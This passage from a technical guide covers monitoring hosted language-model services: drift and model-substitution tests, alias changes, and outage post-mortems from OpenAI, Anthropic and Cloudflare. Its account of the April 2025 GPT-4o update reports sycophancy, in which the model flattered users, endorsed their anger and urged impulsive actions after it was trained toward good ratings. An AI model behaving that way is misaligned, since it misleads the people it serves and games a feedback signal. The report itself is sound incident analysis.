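- **New weights.** The supplier trains the model further, perhaps to make it refuse a newly discovered kind of harmful request. Training on one subject also shifts answers on others.
- **Compression.** Quantisation stores each weight with fewer bits, such as 4 instead of 16. The model then needs less memory and costs less to run, but the rounding slightly changes the odds of every word.
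- **System instructions.** Suppliers often put hidden text in front of the user's message. The version of Grok on the social network X had three incidents in 2025 in which altered instructions reached users.
- **Hardware and serving software.** Different chips and programs round their arithmetic differently, which matters when two words are almost equally likely.
- **Rerouting.** The name leads to another model, either for every request or for a share of them.

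Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026) point out in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* that an endpoint, the network address where a program reaches a model, can look healthy while changes like these occur.

Dated versions help with some of this because they are meant to stay fixed, whereas a supplier may point an alias at a newer model. On 7 October 2026, for example, OpenAI updated the model behind its alias "chat-latest", and recommended the GPT-6 family for production use instead. According to *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026), DeepSeek's alias "deepseek-chat" went through ten documented releases in nineteen months. Of the nine suppliers the paper examined, all offered versioned names, five documented names that a developer can pin, and only two published a list of the dated version each alias currently pointed to.

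Pinning a dated version protects against a moved alias, but the supplier can still change the content filters, hidden instructions or hardware around the model. The developer cannot check the weights either, and the version name in a reply is only the supplier's own statement. Abraham and Bucknall found that none of the nine suppliers let an outsider confirm that the model being served was the one in the supplier's published safety tests. Such confirmation is technically possible, at least for open models. The hosting company Replicate identifies each deployment by a hash of its contents, similar to the package hashes described earlier.

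Retirement notices give developers time to prepare. In *Model deprecations*, Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model. OpenAI's *Deprecations* also sets minimum notice periods, "unless safety or compliance concerns require a faster timeline". The replacement may still behave differently from the old model. Retirement dates can depend on where the developer buys access. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own service on 20 April 2026, but Amazon's cloud listed it for another 143 days.

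A shutdown notice can be unclear about which model names it covers. OpenAI announced that four dated GPT-5 versions would shut down on 10 December 2026. A developer who had pinned one of them asked in the forum thread *Clarification needed* whether the undated name would keep working. Pinning a version only postpones a change of model, so developers still have to test the next one.

### The same questions on a schedule

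The simplest check uses a fixed test set, a list of questions with known answers that a script sends to the model every day or week. For the support assistant, these could be old shopper questions, with answers staff have checked against the retailer's policies. These answers provide some of the labels that live traffic lacks.

Suppose the model gets 92% right at launch and 88% today. To judge whether that could be chance, divide the difference by its standard error:

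z = (p₁ − p₂) / √(2 × p × (1 − p) / n)

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two scores, p is their average, and n is the number of questions in each run.

- With 1,000 questions: 0.04 / √(2 × 0.90 × 0.10 / 1,000) = 0.04 / 0.0134 ≈ 3.0
- With 200 questions: 0.04 / √(2 × 0.90 × 0.10 / 200) = 0.04 / 0.03 ≈ 1.3

By the usual 5% standard, a z above 1.96 or below −1.96 counts as a change, so only the larger test detects this fall. Detection also depends on chance. If the model's true accuracy has dropped from 92% to 88%, a single run of 1,000 questions will detect the drop about 85% of the time, and a run of 200 only about a quarter of the time.

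The 5% standard also means that one test in twenty raises an alarm when nothing has changed, so a daily test would raise about 18 false alarms a year. A 0.1% standard would cut that to about one every three years, but it requires a z of about 3.3, and even the 1,000-question test would then miss the four-point fall more than half the time. Repeating the test after an alarm is usually better, because a real change tends to persist. The repeat needs a large baseline for comparison, because a first run that scored high by chance would make every later run look worse.

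The formula treats the two runs as unrelated samples, which wastes information when the questions are the same. McNemar's test counts only the questions whose result switched. On 200 questions, a fall from 92% to 88% is a net loss of eight. If ten answers went from right to wrong and two from wrong to right, z is 8 / √12, or 2.3, which passes the threshold. If 24 went from right to wrong and 16 from wrong to right, z is 8 / √40, or 1.3, which does not. Some answers switch even when the model hasn't changed. Chen, Zaharia and Zou found that the same version gave different answers at rates of 2.8% and 7.0% when they asked again. At the higher rate, 14 of 200 answers would differ.

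The testing schedule also affects which changes a customer detects. *ChatLog* (2023) tracked ChatGPT on standard test sets, and ChatGPT's score for recognising emotions in text rose from 24.9% in June to 28.9% in July, then fell to 25.1% in September. Anyone who had tested only in June and September would have seen a change of 0.2 percentage points.

Running broad test sets repeatedly gets expensive. The DailyBench project tested five models four times a day and stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day. That is affordable for a company with paying customers, but not for a volunteer monitoring hundreds of endpoints.

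### Comparing two samples of text

A test set only catches changes that turn right answers into wrong ones, or the reverse. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compare the text itself, so they need no answer key. The tester collects replies from the service and replies to the same prompts from a trusted reference, such as the published weights of an open model or the same service last month. The measure is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

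MMD = E[k(a, a′)] + E[k(b, b′)] − 2 × E[k(a, b)]

In this formula, a and a′ are two replies from the reference, b and b′ are two from the service, and E is the average over many pairs. The function k measures how alike two replies are. The version that worked best, the Hamming kernel, counts the positions where both replies have the same word-piece or character.

If two reference replies match in 12 positions on average, two replies from the service also match in 12, and a reference reply and a service reply match in only 9, the MMD is 12 + 12 − (2 × 9) = 6. If both sets of replies came from the same model, a reference reply and a service reply would also match in about 12 positions, and the MMD would be about zero. To see how large the MMD could be by chance, the tester shuffles all the replies together, splits them into two random groups and recalculates it, repeating the process perhaps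 a thousand times. The tester reports a difference if the original MMD is larger than 95% of the shuffled ones.

In simulations with 25 prompts and about ten replies to each, the test detected a typical alteration about three times in four (median power 77.4%). The alterations included compression and watermarking, which biases word choice so that software can later recognise the text. The test was much worse at telling 16-bit weights from 32-bit ones.

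Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial endpoints from nine companies that offered Meta's Llama models in summer 2024. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Eleven endpoints differed from the weights Meta had released, even though the test accepted both 16-bit and 32-bit versions as genuine. Perplexity's endpoints failed every test, and its copy of one small Llama model was about as far from the original as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. Liang disclosed that he had co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints all passed.

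*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) reports that the test detected compression in smaller models less than 20% of the time, and usually only about 5% of the time, which is no better than guessing at the 5% significance level. It also found large distances between copies of the same model run on different serving software, even at a reputable host. The eleven failures are therefore good evidence that something differed, but weaker evidence that the companies had lowered quality to save money.

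### Reading the odds instead of the words

Before producing each token (a word or piece of a word), a language model calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The text shows only the token it picked. Some suppliers also return the probabilities of the few most likely tokens, usually as logarithms. These contain much more information than the text alone, just as seeing how a die is weighted tells you more than rolling it once.

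*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that repeatedly sends the model a single letter, "x", and asks for one token. The test averages the log probability of each candidate token, because the values vary slightly between identical requests, depending partly on which other requests the machine is processing. It then compares the averages from two periods. If three candidates averaged −0.5, −1.6 and −2.9 last week and −0.6, −1.5 and −3.3 this week, the test statistic is the mean of the differences 0.1, 0.1 and 0.4, which is 0.2. Repeatedly shuffling the samples between the two periods and recalculating the statistic shows whether chance could produce a difference that large.

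A prompt of just the letter "x" can reveal a change made to, say, medical answers, because further training and compression usually alter weights throughout the model, which shifts nearly every probability a little. In the experiments, the test could detect a single step of extra training on one example.

Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 endpoints from ten suppliers hourly for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. All but three affected open-weight models, whose weights are public and which users might expect to stay the same. They found none in the 19 OpenAI endpoints. Nobody could confirm most of the 37 suspected changes. When the researchers asked suppliers about earlier suspected changes, xAI and Fireworks did not reply, and Lambda and Nebius said they could not share details.

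The main obstacle is access to token probabilities. Only 23% of the endpoints that responded on OpenRouter, a gateway to hundreds of models, returned them. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that doesn't need them. At temperature zero, a model should always choose its most likely token, so most prompts produce the same first token every time. The method uses "border inputs", the few prompts that leave two tokens almost exactly tied, so that the reply varies between them. Even a tiny change to the model usually breaks the tie, and one of the tokens stops appearing.

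They found at least one such prompt for 78% of 131 endpoints. In a separate run, they checked 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and saw lasting changes in eight. Together AI's public changelog explains one of these changes. On 29 January 2026, the company redirected requests for a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters to a different one with 14 billion. Developers who relied on the version number in the model's name would have missed the change unless they also read the changelog.

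### Audits of model substitution

Since 2025, much of the research has turned from accidental changes to suppliers that may be selling one model under another's name. The clearest cases come from resellers. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) identified 17 unofficial services that resell access to well-known models, and found 187 research papers that had used them. They examined three of the services in detail, and 11 of the 24 endpoints failed a fingerprint test, which compares a model's replies with those of known models. On medical exam questions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.8% through the official service and about 37% through the resellers. Zhang and colleagues caution that a fingerprint match is evidence of substitution but not proof, and does not show intent.

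An audit no longer has to be expensive. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a test based on how models choose a random number or colour, since they give some answers more often than others. The auditor asks five such questions 50 times each and compares the tallies with 1,000 earlier answers per question from the official service. The 250 requests cost under five cents and require no access to the model's weights. In tests with 16 current models, including Claude and GPT-6 versions, the method reliably distinguished complete substitutes from the real model. But it can also reject a genuine model when the reseller has only changed a setting.

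That problem is worse if a supplier swaps the model for only some requests. *API-TAIL* (2026), from TokenRhythm Technologies, notes that honest suppliers also use different temperatures, repetition penalties and default instructions. A test that has to accept all of these as legitimate needs a higher alarm threshold. With thresholds set that way, both Model Equality Testing and a newer method, the rank-based uniformity test, had zero statistical power to detect a supplier that swapped the model for 10% of 200 requests.

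The rank-based test, introduced in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025), compares each reply from the service with about 100 from a local copy of the model. If the models are the same, the service's reply is equally likely to take any rank among the local replies. API-TAIL also uses a local copy, but to score how surprising each reply would be from the claimed model. It then adjusts for any shift across the whole batch, such as one caused by a different temperature, and counts the replies that still have unusual scores.

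The test detected 10% substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 set-ups, and raised false alarms in at most 6.9% of audits of any ordinary honest endpoint. But it detected nothing in one realistic set-up, where the substitute was the previous release of the same model on its developer's own platform. The comparison also comes from the company that designed the winning test and adapted the competing tests.

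Tests can disagree about the same service. *AgentProv* (2026) ran three tests on nine live endpoints. Its own test, which checks the model's choice of software tools, accepted seven endpoints, the rank-based test accepted two, and Model Equality Testing accepted one. All three could be right, because they measure different things. Current tests are also much better at showing that a service differs from its reference than at showing why. In *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026), an audit flagged a substituted model 78% of the time, but it also flagged the genuine model 61% of the time when only the amount of reasoning had changed.

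### Choosing a test

The study of token probabilities compared three approaches on small, deliberate changes to five open models. The detection score below is the chance that a changed model looks more suspicious than an unchanged one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Costs assume one round of samples every hour for a year at GPT-4.1 prices. The border-input figures come from a later, larger set of altered models, so they are only roughly comparable with the others.

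| Method | Access needed | Yearly cost | Detection score | Could a supplier recognise the test? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed test set (100 algebra questions) | Replies and an answer key | $332 | 0.88 | Easily if the questions are public, hardly if they come from real traffic |
| Model Equality Testing | Replies and a trusted sample | $146 | 0.67 | Hardly, if the prompts resemble real traffic |
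| Token probabilities | Probabilities from the supplier | $0.14 | 0.92 | Easily: one letter in, one token out |
| Border inputs | Replies at temperature zero | About $2.20 | 0.90 | Easily, for the same reason |

The cheapest tests are the easiest for a supplier to recognise. A supplier could send every request consisting only of "x" to the original model and everything else to a cheaper one. There is no evidence that any large supplier does this, and getting caught would hurt it more than an undisclosed update would. A supplier can also block such tests unintentionally. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring replies of at least 16 tokens from its GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, which ruled out requests for one-token replies there.

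Contracts can also restrict testing. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of the nine suppliers had terms that prohibited benchmarking or could be read as prohibiting it. Such terms are probably not aimed at a retailer's support assistant, but its developer should check them before publishing any results.

That developer would probably do best to run a cheap probe every hour and a private test set of about 1,000 real questions every week, as well as whenever the probe detects a change. Model Equality Testing is more useful for choosing between hosts of an open model. With a closed model, the developer can only compare the service with its own earlier outputs or with another seller of the same model.

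### When a change becomes an incident

A statistical test checks only whether a model's replies come from the same distribution as before. A detected change is not an incident if it harms nobody and breaks nothing. It can even be an improvement, as when GPT-3.5 became better at identifying prime numbers in 2023. One of the 37 changes in the probability study was probably a superficial change in how the host converted tokens to text, since the probabilities stayed the same. Gao and colleagues found only a moderate link between the statistical distance between two endpoints and the difference in their scores on a programming test.

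A daily test at the 5% level raises about 18 false alarms a year, so if an endpoint really changes about once a year, most initial alarms will be false. The developer's team should therefore repeat the test before paging an engineer, then check whether anyone on the team changed a prompt or setting that day, and read the supplier's changelog.

If the change persists, the private test set shows how it affects users. If the assistant now writes shorter replies but still gives the correct returns period, the change calls for a note in the log and a new baseline. If the assistant now tells shoppers that they have 60 days instead of 30, the change is an incident, even if the overall score has dropped by only half a point. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti and Oyinloye, 2026) recommends writing down in advance how the model must behave, grouping the tests by risk, and blocking any update that fails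 them. The paper's trials across several model versions suggest that targeted tests can reveal faults that an overall score hides.

A developer can block an update only when it controls the timing. After a silent change, the new model is already answering shoppers, and the supplier may refuse to explain or undo the change. The developer can rewrite its instructions to the model, move to another dated version, switch to a different supplier, or turn the assistant off until one of those works.

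## 2024 to 2026: outages and degraded models at large suppliers

A supplier can see far more of its own service than its customers can, so its post-mortems give a rough idea of how quickly anyone could have noticed a fault. In the cases OpenAI, Anthropic and Cloudflare have written up since 2024, automatic checks caught outages within minutes, although repairs took hours. Declines in answer quality took days or weeks to confirm, mostly through user complaints.

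### The telemetry that took down ChatGPT

OpenAI runs its services on hundreds of clusters managed by Kubernetes, open-source software that spreads work across many machines. Each cluster has a control plane, which administers it, and a data plane, which does the work. According to OpenAI's *API, ChatGPT & Sora Facing Issues*, the company installed a telemetry service (software that collects measurements) on 11 December 2024 to monitor its control planes better. A configuration error made every machine send resource-intensive requests to its cluster's control plane, and each request took more work to process in a larger cluster. If the work per request grew in proportion to cluster size, a cluster with ten times as many machines had a hundred times the load.

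OpenAI had tested the new service the day before, but the test cluster was too small to reveal the problem. It had checked the service's processor and memory use on every cluster, but not the load on the control plane. When the control planes of most large clusters failed, so did the lookup system that programs used to find one another. Each machine stored a copy of recent addresses, so for up to 20 minutes most programs worked normally and the rollout continued.

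Alerts reached engineers at 3:13 p.m. Pacific time, three minutes before customers were affected. The engineers knew the cause by 3:16, but the rollout continued until 3:20. They needed the control plane to remove the telemetry service, but it was too overloaded to respond. They shrank clusters, blocked administrative requests and added capacity at the same time until they could reach the control plane again. The first cluster recovered at 4:36 and the last at 7:38.

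The incident lasted four hours and 22 minutes even though it was detected almost immediately. A total outage of that length would use up six months of the error budget for a service with a 99.9% availability target. OpenAI promised staged rollouts with monitoring that also covers the health of the cluster, and an emergency way into the control plane. A developer adding monitoring to its own service should likewise install it on a few machines first, then wait until all cached data has expired before installing it on more.

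### The GPT-4o update that flattered users

On Thursday 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing a new version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT, and it completed the release the next day. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts and anger, and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday the company could see the problem from early use and feedback. It changed the model's system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. The rollback took about 24 hours.

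In OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company describes what it knew before the launch:

- Its standard evaluations, which cover subjects such as maths, coding and personality, generally looked good.
- In an A/B test, which gives a new version to a small share of users and compares the results, people seemed to like it.
- The safety tests that could block a launch mostly concerned malicious users. No launch test measured sycophancy.
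- Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, though they were more worried about its tone than about flattery as such.

OpenAI launched the update anyway because of the A/B result, and later called this "the wrong call". The A/B test was weaker evidence than it looked, because it counted users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the update had added a training reward based on the same kind of rating. A model trained partly to get good ratings will probably get them whether or not its answers have improved.

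The customer-support assistant from the earlier sections could fail in the same way. A shopper who is wrongly told she has 60 days to return her shoes will rate the answer highly. Ratings help the developer find rude or confusing replies, but the developer also needs to check answers against the returns policy.

### Three faults at once in Claude

In August and September 2025, three separate faults made Anthropic's Claude models give worse answers. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes them in unusual detail.

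| Fault | Models | Began | Fixed | Share of requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | Sonnet 4 | 5 August | From 4 September | 0.8% at first, 16% in the worst hour |
| Corrupted output | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | 25 August | 2 September | Not given |
| Compiler bug | Haiku 3.5, possibly Opus 3 and Sonnet 4 | 25 or 26 August | 4 September (Haiku 3.5), 12 September (Opus 3) | Not given |

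The first fault sent ordinary requests to servers that Anthropic had set up for an upcoming million-token context window (the text a model can take in at once). On 29 August a routine load-balancing change sent many more requests there, and the share of misrouted requests peaked on 31 August. The routing was "sticky", so a user who reached a wrong server was likely to stay on it. About 30% of users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message sent to a wrong server.

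The second fault was a wrong setting on servers that use TPUs, Google's AI chips. It occasionally caused the model to give a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context. Some people who asked a question in English got Thai or Chinese characters in the middle of the answer, and some generated code had obvious syntax errors.

The third problem affected how Claude chooses tokens on TPUs. Before choosing a token, Claude narrows the candidates to the most probable ones. On TPUs the model is spread over many chips, whose rankings have to match. Anthropic's code worked in 16-bit numbers, but the compiler, which turns code into instructions for the chip, converted some steps to 32 bits for speed. The chips' rankings then sometimes differed on which token was most likely, and that token was dropped from the candidates. Anthropic had seen this symptom in December 2024 and added a workaround.

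In late August 2025, Anthropic fixed the rounding problem and removed the workaround, which had also been hiding a second bug. A fast, approximate method of finding the most probable tokens sometimes returned completely wrong results, but only for certain batch sizes and configurations. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time, and turning on debugging tools could change the outcome. Anthropic switched to the exact method, which was slightly less efficient.

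Users began complaining in early August. Anthropic could not at first distinguish these complaints from the usual variation in feedback, and it did not open an investigation until late August. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with that day's load-balancing change. Each fault produced different symptoms on different platforms, so the reports seemed to contradict one another. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not submitted as feedback.

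The company's evaluations missed the problem partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. The drop in score would also have been hard to detect. If a model normally gets 90% of test questions right, and 0.8% of requests go to servers that always answer wrongly, its score falls by 0.72 points. By the standard-error formula in the previous section, each run would need nearly 14,000 questions to have even a 50% chance of detecting that. The real effect was smaller, since many misrouted requests still got decent answers. An ordinary test can detect the problem when 16% of requests are misrouted, but only if the test goes through the same routing as customers' traffic. Anthropic has since said that it will run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems.

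Other signs were easier to check for. Software can count Thai characters in answers to English questions without knowing the right answers, and Anthropic later added such a test to its release process. The support assistant's developer could have run the same check on its own logs from the first day.

The public notices were less reliable than the post-mortem. On 12 September, Anthropic wrote in *Model output quality* (2025) that it had deployed mitigations for every root cause and saw no ongoing issues. According to the post-mortem, the routing fix reached all of Anthropic's own platforms and Google's cloud only by 16 September, and was still being rolled out to Bedrock, Amazon's service for hosted models.

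### Claude Code in the spring of 2026

The most instructive post-mortem of 2026 also comes from Anthropic, and it concerns a product whose underlying model had not changed. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces about six weeks of complaints to three changes in the software around the model:

- On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning from high to medium, because long pauses made the program look frozen. It told users, but many disliked the result, and it reversed the change on 7 April.
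- On 26 March, it began deleting old reasoning when somebody returned to a session after more than an hour. A bug repeated the deletion at every later step, so Claude kept losing track of why it was doing things. The fix came on 10 April.
- On 16 April, it added an instruction to keep final answers under 100 words unless the task needed more. This made the code worse, and Anthropic withdrew it on 20 April.

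The deletion bug got past human and automated code review, several kinds of automated test, and employees' own use of the product. Two unrelated internal experiments made it harder to reproduce. The length instruction went through weeks of testing with no drop in the chosen evaluations. When Anthropic later ran a broader set of evaluations, scores on one of them fell 3%.

InfoQ (2026) reports that Stella Laurenzo analysed 6,852 of her Claude Code session files, containing 234,760 tool calls, and found that the program had shifted from researching a problem first to editing straight away. The post-mortem does not confirm everything in her report, but the symptoms she describes closely match those in the post-mortem. Counting behaviour in logs does not require knowing the correct answers, and it can be more sensitive to changes than a score for correct answers, because a model may skip its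 research and still get many tasks right. Other users had only their impressions, and Fortune (2026) reports that some felt "gaslit" by the company's response to their complaints.

Anthropic's model interface (API) was unaffected throughout, so the tests for silent model changes run against it would correctly have found nothing. The faults were in the default settings, the instructions and the handling of conversation history, and the support assistant's developer writes its own versions of all three. The incident came only seven months after Anthropic had promised more sensitive evaluations, and the company again blamed the delay partly on the difficulty of telling complaints from normal variation. The second post-mortem makes it harder to believe that better test sets alone will solve this problem.

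### Larger samples of incidents

Companies write long post-mortems mainly about their worst or most public failures, so these cases are a skewed sample. Two studies of Microsoft's internal records and a new public archive cover a broader range of failures.

Chen and colleagues collected hundreds of thousands of generative AI incidents and studied the causes and repairs of a much smaller set of severe ones. Microsoft did not let them publish exact counts. Infrastructure caused 27.2% of the severe incidents, configuration 24.5%, code bugs 21.5%, incorrect use by customers 14.1% and operator errors 12.7%.

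Repairs took about 72% longer for generative AI than for other cloud services, with average times of 1.12 and 0.65 in undisclosed units. Bugs caused more than a fifth of the severe incidents, but engineers seldom repaired the code first, and only 7.6% of the severe incidents ended with a code fix. Improvised measures ended 22.4%, a return to an earlier version ended 15.2%, and 19.7% cleared up by themselves. Incidents that monitors detected ended sooner than those that people reported, partly because many automatic alerts came with a troubleshooting guide.

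*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) argues that automated detection is necessary but not sufficient, citing the study's finding that people reported 38.3% of incidents. The conclusion is probably right, but the study's records end in February 2024 and many of the services were unfinished. The Claude cases support the conclusion better because they involve mature products in 2025 and 2026.

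In the later Microsoft study, from spring 2025, Ranganathan and colleagues traced about 60% of severe incidents to the inference engine, most often because requests timed out or machines ran out of resources. Monitors caught most of the incidents, but, as at OpenAI, fast detection did not guarantee fast repair. A quarter of the incidents in April took more than about 32 hours to mitigate, and a quarter of those in May took more than 49.

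*AIDA* (Wu, 2026) compiles 5,868 publicly visible incidents at 30 providers between January 2025 and October 2026 from status pages, post-mortems and other reports. At the 17 companies that train and serve their own models, 709 disruptions that mattered to developers lasted between one and 24 hours, with an average of 3.6 hours. Where the supplier gave a cause, an upstream cloud service accounted for 27%, a deployment or configuration change for 20%, and too little capacity for 19%.

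These shares are uncertain because 95% of status reports gave no cause. If that proportion holds for the 709 disruptions, the breakdown is based on only about 35 of them. Suppliers may also be more willing to name a cause when another company's cloud service is at fault.

### Two suppliers and one host

The usual protection against a supplier's outage is failover. If the assistant can switch instantly between two suppliers at 99.5% availability each, and the two fail independently, the time when both are down is:

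0.005 × 0.005 × 43,200 minutes ≈ 1.1 minutes a month

Now suppose that both suppliers depend on the same host, which is down 0.1% of the time:

0.001 × 43,200 minutes ≈ 43 minutes a month

The shared host causes about forty times as much simultaneous downtime as independent failures do. A more reliable second supplier would hardly help, because the shared host would still cause 43 minutes of simultaneous downtime even if that supplier never failed for any other reason.

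On 18 November 2025, a failure at Cloudflare, whose network carries and filters traffic for many websites, affected services including OpenAI and Anthropic, according to ThousandEyes, Cisco's network-monitoring business. Cloudflare (2025) explains that a change to database permissions at 11:05 UTC added duplicate rows to a file that helps its software recognise bots. The software crashed when the file exceeded a fixed limit of 200 entries.

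Customers' traffic began to fail at 11:28, and an automated test detected the problem at 11:31. Finding the cause took much longer. Cloudflare rebuilt the file every five minutes, and at first only some of the database machines produced the bad version, so the network kept recovering and failing again. Engineers suspected an attack, partly because the company's status page, which runs on separate infrastructure, coincidentally went down too. At 13:37 they decided to restore an old copy of the file, and most traffic was flowing again by 14:30.

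If OpenAI and Anthropic had both been unreachable for those three hours, a developer using one as the backup for the other would have had as much simultaneous downtime as the calculation that assumes independent outages predicts over about 14 years.

ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all had outages on the morning of 3 September 2026, which Walker (2026), in *Widespread AI outage underway*, called unusual. According to Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026), Grok's maker, SpaceXAI, blamed its computing centre in Memphis and apologised to "impacted compute partners". Anthropic cited an infrastructure issue, and OpenAI a routing error that lasted 34 minutes. ITPro notes that Anthropic had agreed in May to rent all the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 1 data centre, which makes a link between the Grok and Claude outages plausible, but none of the companies has confirmed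 a common cause.

Simultaneous disruptions are also more likely than the figure of 1.1 minutes suggests. Wu counts 887 hours of longer disruptions at OpenAI and 838 at Anthropic over roughly 16,000 hours, or a little over 5% of the time for each. Even if these disruptions were independent, both companies would have one at the same time for about two hours a month. Most of those hours are partial outages, and two at once may still leave the assistant usable. But a developer should not simply multiply the availability figures in two suppliers' contracts.

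A developer can look for shared parts by asking each supplier which clouds, data centres and network companies it uses, although the answer may be incomplete or soon out of date. The developer also needs to check its own systems. If one routing library or one cloud region handles the traffic to both suppliers, that library or region is the common host in the calculation.

### Switching without making things worse

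Moving traffic can also overload the system that receives it. On 10 April 2024, the control plane of one of OpenAI's clusters ran out of memory. Engineers moved users to a healthy cluster, and the extra load brought that one down too, according to OpenAI's *Elevated errors in ChatGPT* (2024). After the three outages of September 2026, some people on X suggested that users leaving Grok and Claude had overwhelmed ChatGPT. OpenAI's routing error better explains its first outage, but the concern is reasonable. If two suppliers carry equal traffic and the second can handle 30% more, it is full once 30% of the first one's traffic moves over. A developer can reduce this risk by reserving capacity with its second supplier.

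Retrying may be enough to handle a partial failure. Anthropic's *Elevated errors across many models* (2026) records that errors on its Sonnet and Opus models reached about 10% on 16 June 2026. The first public notice came six minutes after the errors began. At that error rate, the one-hour alert for a 99.9% objective would have paged a developer after about nine minutes. An automatic retry works immediately, and if failures are independent, one retry reduces the failure rate from 10% to 1%. But when many customers retry at once, they add load to an already degraded system. At Cloudflare, a backlog of login attempts and retries slowed the customer dashboard for most of an hour after the main fault ended.

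The same incident shows the risk of switching back too early. At 18:00 UTC Anthropic posted that a fix was in place, but at 18:15 it posted that errors were continuing. About one in ten requests to Opus 4.8 continued to fail until 19:20. Returning a small share of traffic first and watching the developer's own error rate is safer than relying on the status page.

The best substitute is sometimes the same model on another host. The corrupted output and the compiler bug of 2025 did not affect Claude on Amazon's or Google's clouds. The misrouting peaked at 16% of Sonnet 4 requests on Anthropic's own service and 0.18% on Amazon Bedrock, and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's service. On Microsoft's platform, 96% of the severe incidents in spring 2025 affected only one endpoint, so another endpoint would often have worked. But Ranganathan and colleagues found that engineers ended only 4.5% of incidents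 by rerouting traffic, and the researchers recommend automating rerouting further.

During the 2025 Claude faults, the bad answers arrived as successful replies, so error codes would not have triggered any of these switches. The developer would have needed its own quality check and someone with the authority to act on the results.

### A substitute model needs its own prompts and tests

Using a different model as a backup protects against more kinds of failure, including a bad update to the first model, but takes more preparation. Anthropic spent weeks adjusting Claude Code for Opus 4.7 because each of its models behaves a little differently, and this one tended to write at length. One of the adjustments, a 100-word limit, worsened results on both Opus 4.7 and the older Opus 4.6. Anthropic now runs a broad set of tests on each model whenever it changes Claude Code's instructions, and applies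 changes meant for one model only to that model.

A company that builds both models had this much trouble, so the support assistant's developer should expect more when it moves between suppliers. If the assistant's instructions say to keep answers short, one model might reply that the shopper has 30 days and that the shoes must be unworn, while another might leave out the second condition. The developer needs to write separate instructions for the substitute model, run the private test set on that model with those instructions, and run it again whenever either changes.

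The substitute could fail when it is needed because its credentials have expired or its usage limit is too low for the full traffic. Continuously sending it 1% of real conversations would reveal expired credentials before an outage and provide a recent baseline for its answers. This would not reveal a usage limit that is too low, so the developer should also occasionally send it all the traffic for an hour.

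The assistant may not need a second model for simple questions. Wu found that on the day of an eight-hour AI disruption, about a third fewer operators of trading bots on the Ethereum blockchain released new programs, while the bots already running traded as usual. The operators relied on AI to write the software but not to run it. The assistant's developer could likewise prepare fixed answers to the most common questions, have the retailer approve them, and show them when no model is available.

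## 2025 to 2026: what continuous monitoring of an AI service covers

Error-rate alerts, tests for a changed model and a private set of questions would together catch many of the faults described so far, but not a stranger using the developer's credentials, a log vendor keeping conversations too long, or a mistake that appears only in a retailer's returns records. In 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of NIST, asked people who build, use and test AI systems how they monitor those systems after release and what makes it difficult. Rao and colleagues published the results in March 2026 as NIST AI 800-4.

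They started with 23 papers and drafted a set of monitoring categories from them, with some help from three language models. In April and May 2025 they held three online workshops, with 33, 26 and 157 participants. About 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies took part. Two reviewers then sorted the participants' remarks by theme, and the reading list grew to 87 papers.

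This is a good way to find out what people in the field find difficult, but it cannot show how common each difficulty is, and nobody tested whether any monitoring method works. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) found little evidence on whether such methods work. Of the 78 sources in the review that present a method or tool, 45 give no formal evaluation, 24 report offline or controlled tests, and only nine report tests in live use. For generative AI, most of the evidence comes from outside academic research, including vendors' own claims. Developers should therefore test a monitoring product on their own traffic before relying on it.

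### Six categories and a plan for the support assistant

NIST divides monitoring into six broad categories. Functionality monitoring checks whether a system still works as intended, and operational monitoring checks whether its infrastructure provides consistent service. Human factors monitoring covers how people and the system interact. Security monitoring looks for attacks and misuse, compliance monitoring looks for breaches of laws and internal rules, and large-scale impacts monitoring looks for effects that reach far beyond one user.

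NIST sets no thresholds or schedules, so the figures in this plan for the customer-support assistant are examples that its developer would need to adjust.

| Category | Signal | Where recorded | How often checked | What triggers action | Who receives it | Who has the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Correct answers to 1,000 private test questions | Test log | Weekly, and after any known change | Score two points below baseline, or a wrong returns period | Engineer in charge of answer quality | Developer alone |
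| Operations | Requests that fail or take over ten seconds | Request traces | Every minute | 1.44% of requests over one hour | On-call engineer | Developer alone |
| Human factors | Shoppers who repeat a question or ask for a person | Conversation records on the developer's servers | Daily | 50% above the four-week average for a topic | Product manager, then the retailer | Developer alone |
| Security | Use of the developer's credentials from an unknown address | Suppliers' access logs | Hourly | One unexplained use | Head of security | Model supplier and log vendor |
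| Compliance | Conversations kept past the agreed deletion date | Log vendor's storage records | Monthly | One conversation | Privacy officer, then the retailer | Log vendor |
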